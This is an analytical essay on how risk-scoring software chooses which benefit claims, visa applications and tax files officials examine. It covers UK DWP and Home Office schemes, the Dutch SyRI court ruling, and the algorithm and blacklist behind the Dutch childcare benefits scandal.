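# Automated case selection and information filtering as hidden decision-making

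## How choosing which cases to examine decides their outcome

Case selection is the step at which an authority picks which of its cases a human will examine. The cases may be tax returns, benefit claims, visa applications, air passengers, city blocks or intercepted emails, and there are usually far too many to examine them all. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays more than 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The country's visa service handled about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16, according to borders inspector David Bolt's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). Software now does much of the choosing. It typically gives each case a risk score, a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain a problem or how large the problem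 would be, and staff get the highest-ranked cases.

If a case is not selected, the authority pays the claim or accepts the return and closes the file without anyone having looked at it. Authorities tend to describe this sorting as preparation for a later decision by an official, but that is true only of the selected cases.

### Where the record places the decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps to locate the step by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A smoke alarm automates the first two and leaves people to choose a response and carry it out, while a sprinkler system automates all four. Earlier researchers had used a single scale of ten levels of automation, and Ben Shneiderman,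 in a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable, presents the four stages as a refinement of that scale. Case selection needs this refinement because the degree of automation differs from stage to stage.

*How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (The Guardian, 2023) diagrams one such process. An algorithm took in personal data from past benefit claims, searched for patterns associated with fraud or error, and scored new claims. The DWP paused payment on high-scoring claims while a caseworker reviewed them. The caseworker either released the money or sent the claim on for further investigation, and the outcome went back into the algorithm.

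The software acquires and analyses the information, while the official record places the decision in the third stage, with the caseworker. That is nearly accurate for a high-scoring claim, except that the payment is paused before any caseworker has chosen to pause it. It is wrong for a low-scoring claim, at least for the fraud and error check, because the claim goes straight to payment without a caseworker deciding anything.

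The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, made the same argument about where the decision happens when campaigners challenged its visa "streaming tool" in 2020. From 2015 the tool rated applications Green, Amber or Red for low, medium or high risk, partly by nationality. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) quotes the ministry's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". This was true on paper, since the process chart that Bolt reproduced has the tool classifying applications at step four and an officer deciding them at step five. But Bolt warned that the tool could become a decision-making tool in practice. The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

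### The arithmetic of selection

An invented example shows how much is settled in the first two stages. A benefits office is paying 1,000,000 claims, of which 20,000 are wrong, and has enough staff to check 5,000. A model scores every claim, and staff examine the 5,000 with the highest scores. The threshold, the lowest score at which the office selects a claim, is therefore whatever score the 5,000th claim has. Staff find that 30% of the claims they examine are wrong, and this share is called the hit rate.

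| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,500 | 3,500 (false positives) | 5,000 |
| Unselected | 18,500 (false negatives) | 976,500 | 995,000 |
| All | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is a selected case that has no problem, and a false negative is an unselected case that has one. In the example, officials find 1,500 wrong claims and put 3,500 people with correct claims through a check. The other 995,000 claims, 18,500 of them wrong, are closed without human review.

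The model performs well, finding fifteen times as many wrong claims as the 100 or so that 5,000 random checks would find. It still finds only 7.5% of all wrong claims. Even a perfect model would find only 25%, because staff can open only 5,000 files. An unselected claim has a 1.86% chance of being wrong, against 2% for claims in general, so not being selected is only weak evidence that a claim is correct. The staffing budget determines the threshold for selection. If the office hired enough people for another 5,000 checks, the claim ranked 5,001st would be reviewed instead of closed, even though nothing about it had changed.

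The Department for Work and Pensions has run a scheme like this for Housing Benefit, which local councils administer to help tenants with rent. The department's *Appendix A* (2021), which answers councils' questions, describes a monthly file that scores and ranks every claim and marks the 400,000 highest-scoring nationwide. Councils with spare staff review claims further down their lists. The predictors include the claimant's age, gender, capital, tenancy type and number of dependants. Large awards also raise the score, which is partly why claims from supported accommodation score high.

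DWP adopted the scheme after a pilot in which 64% of the high-risk claims were wrong. In use, the hit rate was 37%, 34% and 37% over the three years to 2022-23, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and published in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). More than 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed. DWP's guidance lets a council count a review as successful when it ends a claim because the claimant did not comply with requests for information, so some of the hits may reflect a failure to reply rather than an error in the claim.

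The hit rate also describes only the selected row of the table. The table can include the 18,500 missed claims only because the example is invented. A real authority would not know that number, because it learns the true outcome only for the cases it examines. Statisticians call this situation selective labels.

### How selection settles outcomes

Most cases are not selected for examination, and that settles their outcome. Palmiotto explains that under the EU's rules for ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, a traveller whose data produce no hit receives the authorisation automatically, and an official becomes involved only if there is a hit. British visa officers formally decided every application, but at Croydon, where the daily benchmark was 75 decisions for Green visitor applications and 25 for Red, they refused only 3.64% of the Greens in early 2017. EIN's *Independent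 Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* quotes a later inspection, in which the grant rate for Greens at Croydon had reached 99.5% and Bolt found it "less clear" that officers were assessing all of them on their individual merits.

Being passed over for review can harm a claimant. Someone who has made an honest mistake keeps receiving money that DWP may later want back, and someone whom the council underpays stays underpaid. DWP's measure of how well councils manage their Housing Benefit caseload counts only reductions in entitlement. The department reasons that unidentified reductions far outweigh increases and that combining the two would make the measure less clear, though it accepts that a review is likely to find both.

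Selection can also harm people before anyone has found a problem, and whether or not there is one. In the benefits system, the most serious harm is loss of income. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) cites a parliamentary answer on claims suspended pending examination by DWP's Risk Review Team, which matches claimants' data against other records. The answer gave totals of 177,638 suspensions and 7,221 reinstated claims. The gap could mean that most of the suspended claims were bad, or that many people gave up or were still waiting. The two totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

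The effect of a flag on a claimant depends on policy, which can change. Big Issue quoted an official as saying of claims flagged by DWP's fraud-detection software, "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend." The news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* says the change followed feedback from claimants and elected representatives. Lawyers for a migrants' charity disputed how far the change went. In a legal letter published by the Public Law Project (2024), they wrote that, in the experience of the charity's clients, DWP still routinely suspended payments without a caseworker's review.

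Milder procedures can have the same result. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a page for claimants in 2026/27, says that being selected does not mean being under suspicion, but that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month. Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* reports that Wandsworth council ended a woman's award when she did not supply proof of income and more than a year of benefit calculations, and she fell over £20,000 behind with her rent. Her barrister suspected that the Housing Benefit algorithm had prompted the inquiry, but this was not confirmed. Checks outside the benefits system can intrude further into private life. Palmiotto describes couples whom a Home Office tool had flagged for possible sham marriage. The flag could delay the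 wedding by up to seventy days, and officials questioned couples about their sex lives and searched homes to see whether they shared a bed.

The Guardian noted, however, that the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, looked at algorithms in 11 local authorities and reported no evidence that they had caused claimants harm or financial detriment. The sample is small, and the finding concerns councils' own use of such tools more than DWP's suspensions, but it is a reason not to assume that every flag causes harm.

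Selection also influences the official who examines a case. Parasuraman and his co-authors observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and a reviewer's work changes because the reviewer starts from what the system passes on, which may sometimes be very little. According to the same legal letter, the training materials DWP had disclosed do not indicate whether caseworkers learn why a claim was flagged. A caseworker who does not know the reason cannot tell whether it was a bad one, and must search the whole claim or guess.

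A reviewer may also be told too much. Bolt worried that the coloured ratings led to confirmation bias, with officers looking for evidence that fitted the rating and discounting evidence against it. Croydon's officers refused 51.41% of Red visitor applications and 18.92% of Ambers, but either biased officers or an accurate tool would produce that gap. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them, which is stronger evidence of bias. Still, officers granted nearly half of the Red visitor applications, and among applications to settle in the country they granted a larger share of Reds (72%) than of Ambers (62.5%). Bolt's later inspection found that officers did assess Reds individually. The rating seems to have influenced decisions most when officers had the least time to read the application.

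*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) argues that automating the early steps of a process can rule out later outcomes even when a human is involved, and that focusing on the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, adds that this presorting happens in back-end systems largely invisible to the people it affects. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that a credit score counts as an automated decision under data protection law when it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. Palmiotto notes that it is still unsettled how far this test reaches in other areas. A score can affect the outcome in those areas whether or not the test applies.

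### Why only some of the errors come to light

False positives are more likely to be noticed than false negatives. A claimant whose payments stop knows something has happened, even without knowing why, and can complain, go to a member of parliament or find a lawyer. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told the House of Commons about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits DWP had suspended pending review. After a false negative, the claimant has no reason to object and may not know of the error, and the office has no file to reopen.

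Internal checking can widen the gap. In the visa system, managers had to review anomalous decisions, such as a refused Green or a granted Red. They did not have to review granted Greens, which were the majority of all applications, so the checks were not designed to catch cases where the tool wrongly rated an application Green and the officer granted it. Officers at Croydon departed from the ratings more than 3,600 times in two months, and the office had five managers to review those decisions, while following a rating created no extra work for anyone.

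An authority that adjusts its system based on the feedback it receives will therefore respond to only part of the evidence. Complaints push it to select fewer people or treat them more gently, as DWP did over suspensions, while savings figures push it to select more. It can't learn from either how many wrong claims it closed without examining them.

### The case for automated selection

An authority still has to select cases, because it cannot examine all of them. If it does not use software, the choice will depend on chance, tip-offs or officials' hunches. Despite his criticism, Bolt called it sensible to sort visa applications, given how many there were.

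Random selection gives every claimant the same chance of being checked, but it burdens many people whose claims are correct. To find the 1,500 wrong claims in the invented example, the office would have to check 75,000 claims at random, 73,500 of them correct. With the model, it finds the same number while checking 3,500 correct claims. Anyone concerned about false positives therefore has reason to want a good model. Tip-offs depend on who has a hostile neighbour or a former partner with a grudge. Officials may have shrewd hunches, but they seldom write them down, and hunches are hard to test for prejudice.

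A model that selects cases can be tested, and the results can put on record a bias that would go unrecorded in a caseworker's judgment. Since 2022, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to people newly claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office reports that DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. DWP's own fairness analysis for 2024-25 showed that the model sent too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. DWP could examine only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law because it lacked data on the others, and it kept the model running.

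Other selection rules are simpler. According to Lewes and Eastbourne Councils' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, DWP asked for a review in 2025/26 of every pension-age Housing Benefit claim without Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes. A claimant can understand such a rule and see that it applies to others. But staff must check every claim in the category, including those unlikely to contain errors.

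Whether the scoring pays for itself depends on which costs are counted. The Housing Benefit reviews returned £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021/22, even though about two-thirds of them found nothing wrong, but that figure leaves out the claimants' time and worry. Targeted reviews also don't always find errors more often than random checks. DWP's Targeted Case Review, which Currie and Spring describe as checking a sample of automatically flagged Universal Credit claims, found that 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. The department's random sample for its annual fraud and error statistics found 24%. DWP told the auditors that the two figures are hard to compare because the random sample counts any error above 10p, while the targeted review focuses on larger sums. That objection is fair, so judging whether a selection method is better than random selection requires the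 value of the errors as well as the hit rate.

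## SyRI: risk reports on residents of poor Dutch neighbourhoods

System Risk Indication (Systeem Risico Indicatie, SyRI), a Dutch scheme that a court stopped in 2020, linked the records of several authorities to pick out people who might be breaking the rules on benefits, taxes or employment. It searched more widely than Britain's Housing Benefit scheme, which ranks claims for a single benefit. For each person SyRI selected, the authorities received a risk report identifying that person as worth investigating.

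The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that stopped SyRI, traces the practice back to 2003, when Dutch authorities agreed to run joint "intervention teams" against fraud. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities, presumably because a home that uses almost no water may be empty. The data protection authority objected, and investigators moved the data linking into a closed environment they called the "black box", which ran until 2010. SyRI gained a statutory basis in January 2014. The memorandum accompanying the bill to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, was based on the principle that authorities should use the data they already hold to prevent and detect abuse.

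### From request to risk report

A project began when two or more authorities formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to apply SyRI. Municipalities, the Employee Insurance Agency, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. The police and prosecutors could not request a project or supply data, but they could ask for the risk reports.

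The request had to state the project's aim, the data each authority would supply, and the risk model and indicators. Each authority judged whether its own data were necessary. A steering group drawn largely from the same authorities advised the minister, who announced approved projects in the Government Gazette.

The law listed 17 categories of data, covering a person's work, fines, taxes, property, housing, schooling subsidies, pension, debts, benefits, permits, health insurance status and any duty to follow a civic integration programme. It allowed no others, but the court found it hard to think of personal data that the list left out.

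The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, merged the files. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept a separate key. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model, which awarded points for each indicator a person matched. Anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off became a potential hit. The State gave the example of someone who drew social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance for a married couple. Legislators had mentioned a person who rented several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time.

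Rarer indicators scored more points, but rarity alone is weak evidence of fraud because unusual circumstances often have innocent explanations. The State said the inspectorate had verified the indicators in practice, but it did not show the court how.

The agency decoded the potential hits and sent them to the labour inspectorate's analysis unit, then destroyed its own files within four weeks. Analysts studied the hits by name, tried to remove errors and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then issued the risk reports to the authorities in the project. A report contained a finding of increased risk about a named person or company and the linked data behind it. The minister could keep it in a register for up to two years. The judgment gives the period for which an authority could use the report as two years in its description of the law but 20 months in its assessment.

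The authorities that received the reports carried out any investigation themselves. Within 20 months of the project's start, they had to tell the minister what each report had led to or why they had not followed it up, and the inspectorate could adjust the model in response. This feedback covered only people with a risk report. If a person was flagged but no report was made, the law required officials to destroy the data within four weeks of the analysis. This protected the person's privacy but also removed the records needed to find out whom the analysts had wrongly ruled out.

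Residents usually knew little of this. The law required the notice in the Gazette and let people ask whether the register held a report on them, but it did not require anyone to tell them that SyRI had processed their data or that a report existed. Officials could choose to send residents a model letter, as they did in one Rotterdam project.

### Where SyRI ran and what it found

Between 2008 and 2014 the intervention teams ran 160 projects, 22 of them with SyRI or its precursors. Of the 21 completed projects, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods. The minister said these projects were also meant to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoided it.

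Five more projects followed the 2014 law. One was called G.A.L.O.P. II. The other four covered the Afrikaander neighbourhood in Rotterdam, where the project targeted address fraud; Bloemhof and Hillesluis, also in Rotterdam; "vulnerable neighbourhoods" in Capelle aan den IJssel; and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. At the hearing, the State confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

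There is little public evidence of SyRI's results. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a June 2019 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. The Gazette had announced the Bloemhof and Schalkwijk projects only in 2018, so the authorities there may still have been investigating. The claimants in the court case also argued that the projects had produced nothing. The judgment does not give the number of residents whose data was used, the number of risk reports or the number of confirmed violations, so a hit rate cannot be calculated from it.

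The State estimated the wider problem at €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. These estimates persuaded the court that fraud was a serious matter, but they do not measure how much fraud SyRI found. The court held that human rights law did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

### The case before the district court

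A coalition of civil society groups sued the State in March 2018. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First and an association that defends the privacy of psychotherapy patients. The trade union federation FNV joined their side. Two writers also sued in their own names, but the court ruled their claims inadmissible because they had not shown any concrete connection between their lives and the data in SyRI. Such a connection would have been hard to show because the law obliged no one to tell them much.

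The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that secretly sorted citizens into risk profiles. The State replied that it merely compared existing facts with a "simple decision tree" to find discrepancies, and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence. An authority still had to examine a discrepancy before making any decision with legal consequences. The State saw a risk report as only a reason to look further, much as the Home Office had said that its visa tool only allocated applications.

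The judges could not check this description because the State had withheld the model and its indicators from them as well as from the public. The State argued that citizens would otherwise adjust their behaviour. Based on what ministers had told parliament, the court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at that time, but it noted that the law allowed both.

The court then applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion. The court accepted the aim of fighting fraud and agreed that the authorities should use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation failed the fair-balance test, so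 it did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis.

Secrecy was decisive because it prevented anyone from judging whether the intrusion was proportionate. Without knowing the indicators, people named in a risk report could hardly contest it, and others whose data was processed could not tell whether the authorities had been right to process it. The court could not assess whether the model was biased or whether it needed so much data. Review by human analysts did not solve the problem, since their method was also secret.

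The court did not, however, require the model to be published. It held that the law had to provide insight into the model "or at least" further safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. The court also refused to order the State to disclose the models from G.A.L.O.P. II and Capelle, noting that the claimants could seek them through the administrative courts.

Weak oversight was the other main defect. Each authority assessed the need for its own files, but nobody independent assessed the combined set before a project started. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on that group, could take part in projects and chose which hits became risk reports. The State had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for each project, though there had been only five since the law took effect.

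The court did not reject risk profiling in general. Earlier Dutch rulings had allowed authorities to link files to select cases for inspection. The court distinguished those cases from SyRI because they involved limited data and profiles with objective criteria.

### What the court said about being selected

The claimants argued that issuing a risk report was itself an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that SyRI was not aimed at producing legal effects, but that a risk report had a "similarly significant effect" on the private life of the person it named. It reached this conclusion because the authorities could store and use the report for a long time, and because police and prosecutors could obtain it. The court held this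 even though a report might never lead to an investigation and an authority could not base a penalty on the report alone.

This answered the State's defence, because it meant that selection could affect a person before any official had looked further. The court gave no opinion on whether a risk report met the definition of an automated decision, or whether one of the exceptions applied. It considered the question irrelevant to its review under Article 8 and used the significant effect only to judge how serious the intrusion was. It also did not decide whether SyRI breached other GDPR provisions or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

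The court also did not decide whether SyRI had discriminated. The claimants described a feedback loop in which authorities search poor districts, find more irregularities there than in places they do not search, and so confirm the districts' bad reputation. The UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty supported them. The court replied that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because the model was secret, the court could not tell whether the State had dealt with that risk.

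### Criticism of the judgment

Some critics argue that the court stretched Article 8 too far. Appelman and colleagues object that it used principles from the GDPR to interpret the Convention, although the EU and the Council of Europe are separate legal orders. EU law must protect rights at least as well as the Convention does, but that does not mean the Convention includes the EU's extra protections. The court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside Article 8. They suggest that its approach let it avoid a more technical analysis and possibly a referral to the EU's Court of Justice.

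The State's position also has some merit. The court set aside a law passed by parliament, although it did not find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. People who know what a model looks for can also try to evade it. The risk of evasion could justify hiding the indicators from the public, but it is a much weaker reason for giving judges nothing they could verify. The ruling left room for a confidential model under independent supervision.

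Appelman and colleagues argue that the court did not go far enough. They say that it skipped the question of a proper legal basis, and so treated secrecy as a defect that sufficient safeguards could fix. They also say that it dealt with discrimination as a problem of transparency instead of applying the Convention's ban on discrimination. This criticism seems right, because the State could have published the model, appointed an independent reviewer and still run SyRI in the same poor districts, and the judgment would have offered few grounds for objecting.

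They also read the ruling as requiring governments to tell people their risk scores. That overstates it, since the court allowed for other safeguards.

### The law after SyRI

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding on the successful claimants and those whose interests they represent, which in Privacy First's case means all Dutch citizens. It left in force a more general provision that lets the same authorities exchange data, and it refused to order the destruction of everything SyRI had collected.

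The provisions stayed on the statute book, but a pending bill on proactive services by benefit agencies would remove them. The Tweede Kamer's *Nota van wijziging* (2026), an amendment from May, corrects a numbering error in the bill so that the right articles lapse, retroactively from the date of the judgment. The bill was still before a committee on 7 September 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026).

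Meanwhile the government had proposed a broader data-sharing law, which opponents called "Super SyRI". After several revisions parliament passed it as the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden, WGS). The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) gives the act's start date as 1 March 2025. The act covers four existing partnerships, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and complex cases involving both care and public safety. They do not deal mainly with ordinary benefit fraud, but the partnership against organised crime includes municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate, all of which could request SyRI projects.

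*Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) addresses several of the court's objections. A partnership that uses automated analysis must publicly explain its patterns and indicators, or the logic behind them, and may not use algorithms whose results cannot be traced and checked. Before the partnership passes on a result, a person must assess whether the analysis produced it with due care. The partnership must also commission regular privacy audits and send the results to the data protection authority.

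However, the act's definition of automated analysis covers only the forms that the government designates by decree, so most of these safeguards depend on that choice. Every partnership must have a committee to assess whether new processing is lawful, but the participating authorities set it up and its role is advisory, which makes it similar to SyRI's steering group. Partnerships can normally keep personal data for up to five years, compared with two under SyRI.

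The act also lets the government create further partnerships by decree, including ones that target large-scale or systematic misuse of public funds. Such partnerships could again link data to detect welfare fraud, as SyRI did. A second act, the Staatsblad's *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), narrows this power from a date to be set by royal decree. Under it, the government may create a partnership by decree only when the matter cannot wait for legislation, and must then submit a bill as soon as possible. If either house rejects the bill, the government must withdraw the decree.

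The trade publication Computable reported that FNV and the national council of benefit clients feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud. The data protection authority had opposed several drafts of the act. Computable also wrote that people would be notified when organisations exchanged their data, which would be a clear improvement on SyRI, although the act leaves it to a decree to set out how they will be informed. The justice minister must report to parliament on the act's effectiveness by March 2030, five years after it took effect.

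## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay large sums in childcare benefit. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Human investigators, a harsh repayment rule and the courts that upheld the rule probably caused most of the harm, though people often cite the affair as a leading case of harm by algorithm. Toeslagen used a model to choose which applications to check. Unlike SyRI, which linked the records of several authorities, this model scored applications for a single benefit. It discriminated against parents without Dutch nationality.

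Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, and parents on the lowest incomes get the largest share. Toeslagen pays it in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and recovers any excess later. Paying in advance helps parents who could not otherwise pay the bill, but it also makes abuse easier. In one notorious fraud, criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians had already been pressing for tougher enforcement since 2011. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

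### The risk classification model

Most of what is publicly known about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. Toeslagen introduced the model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications and regularly added new examples. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, including the distance between the home and the childcare, the number of children, and whether the applicant held Dutch nationality.

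Once a month the model scored every new application and every change to an existing award. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher the more an application resembled past incorrect ones. Toeslagen sent the 100 highest-scoring applications to officials for a manual check. It told investigators that officials in principle checked everything above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that. If neither the model nor any other check selected an application, it automatically became a formal award and Toeslagen paid it.

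Officials who received a selected application could not see which indicators had produced its score. They could compare the applicant's details with other records, phone the applicant, write to ask for documents or invite the applicant to a counter. The director of Toeslagen said the aim, a reasonable one for a benefit paid in advance, was to catch errors before money went out, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year.

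Toeslagen added the nationality indicator because of findings from its earlier enforcement work. The indicator recorded only whether someone was Dutch, and it counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. Being non-Dutch raised the score but could not by itself produce a high one. The tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013, though the surviving records begin in March 2016. Toeslagen dropped it in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

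Choosing indicators from past enforcement can create a feedback loop like the one the claimants in the SyRI case described. The training examples could cause a similar problem if they included applications that had failed over a missing signature, because the model would then have learned to pick out people who have trouble with forms as well as people who claim too much.

### From a high score to a full repayment demand

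An invented case, based on the procedures that the data protection authority and Amnesty describe, shows how selection could lead to ruin. A single mother with Polish nationality works full time for a low wage and has two children in day care. The care costs €18,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €16,200 and she pays €1,800. When she reports a change in her childcare hours, the software calculates a new award, and her application's score is among the 100 highest that month.

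Her award and the new payment now have to wait for an official. The official does not know why the model chose her, so he asks for the contract, the invoices and proof that she has paid her share. She sends what she has. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer.

The official finds that she has paid only €1,500 of her €1,800 contribution. A proportionate rule might reduce her benefit by €270, in line with the unpaid part of the bill. But Toeslagen held that a parent who had not paid the full contribution had no right to any benefit, so it stops her payments and demands the whole €16,200 back. An unsigned childcare contract could have had the same result.

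An official could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, Toeslagen automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether there had been either. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments. Low earners were the most exposed, because they received the most benefit and so owed the most when Toeslagen reclaimed it. Some families lost their homes, and others went through illness or divorce.

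The model's direct role ends when it sends her application to an official. Another mother with the same €300 shortfall but a lower score would have received her advance without questions, at least until a later check. Selection therefore determined who faced the repayment rule, which then set the amount they lost.

### The findings of 2020 and the fine of 2021

The data protection authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017 and reported three violations in July 2020. Toeslagen had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. It had also used nationality in the risk model and when investigating organised fraud, and the authority found both uses discriminatory as well as unnecessary.

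The authority objected to how the model used nationality but did not rule out considering it. Toeslagen needs to know an applicant's nationality, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit. The model's indicator did not measure lawful residence. It raised the scores of EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and of other foreigners with valid residence permits, although both groups could qualify. The authority held that this indicator was unnecessary because Toeslagen could have used a less intrusive one that combined nationality with registration and residence status.

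The authority's reasoning on discrimination matters for any system that selects cases. Under European human rights law, a state needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently because of nationality, and Toeslagen could not supply them. The authority counted a greater chance of a manual check as a disadvantage in itself, so it did not have to show that anyone had lost money. It did not treat the model as automated decision-making under the GDPR, because an official reviewed the selected applications, but it did classify the automatic awards to everyone else that way and found them lawful.

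In November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The fine included €750,000 for keeping data on second nationalities, €1 million for the risk model and €1 million for the fraud investigations. The usual maximum for such violations was €750,000, but the authority exceeded it for the two discriminatory practices because it considered discrimination by a public body especially serious.

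It also took into account that parents had little choice. Most could not afford childcare without the benefit, so they could not refuse to let Toeslagen use their data. The violations had lasted for years and had probably affected hundreds of thousands of people to some degree. The tax authority had also misled the investigators. In July 2017 it told them it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. It corrected those statements only in April 2019. The minister accepted the findings.

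The decision says that the unnecessary use of nationality put applicants at greater risk of being falsely accused of fraud. It does not estimate how many families the model harmed.

### The fraud blacklist

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, known as FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening). It was separate from the risk classification model and covered ordinary taxpayers as well as people on benefits. DutchNews.nl's *Cash compensation for 13,000 people on tax office blacklist* (2025) traces the list back to 2001 and says it included more than 300,000 people. The data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, gave a figure of 270,000. He said Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality led to extra checks. Officials also treated gifts to mosques as a sign of possible fraud, along with high healthcare bills from people with Eastern European-sounding surnames.

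In 2022, the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for six breaches of privacy law involving the list. The tax authority had stopped using the list in March 2020, when its existence became public. Until then, people on the list could not dispute their entries or link them to an extra check or a refused payment plan.

By March 2025 the tax authority had paid compensation to almost 13,000 people, in sums from €375 to just over €1,000. It had monitored nearly 12,000 of them for too long. The ministry said that most of the others on the blacklist had suffered no disadvantage and would get an apology but no money. People on the list cannot easily challenge that, because a taxpayer cannot tell from a tax inquiry whether the blacklist prompted it.

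### Families affected and compensation by 2026

Just over 69,000 parents registered as possible victims of the childcare benefits scandal. According to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the recovery organisation had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, but government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, mention some exceptions.

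Every parent the organisation recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that amount and 40% received more, and the average was about €40,400. Total payments under these arrangements had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 42,000 recognised parents, well below the number who registered.

Some parents were still waiting for compensation for further losses in early 2026. In a letter of 3 July, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior finance minister, said the operation was moving towards completion. The letter also responded to questions in parliament about a recent ruling by the Council of State and newspaper reports that some parents had received too much. A flat minimum makes overpayment possible, but it also means that parents with small losses do not have to prove each one to the government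 that had wrongly accused them.

### Whether the algorithm caused the scandal

The model probably did not cause most of the harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 8,400 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. Even if every selection had led to a wrongful demand against a different family, that would account for only a fifth of the roughly 42,000 recognised parents. The estimate is rough, since officials may have checked more than 100 applications in months when many scored above 0.8, but it would have to be five times too low for the model to account for all the victims.

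Investigations of childcare agencies could draw in far more families at once. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to pursue people who organised fraud on behalf of others. Its cases usually began with a tip from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax authority. The tip might be that a childminder's recorded hours were wrong or that someone had logged in for many parents from one internet address. Staff then pulled the records of all the parents connected with the tip and summarised them in a "quick scan". The next step was decided at a meeting held every two weeks. Toeslagen had no fixed policy for that decision and relied mainly on the experience of the people attending.

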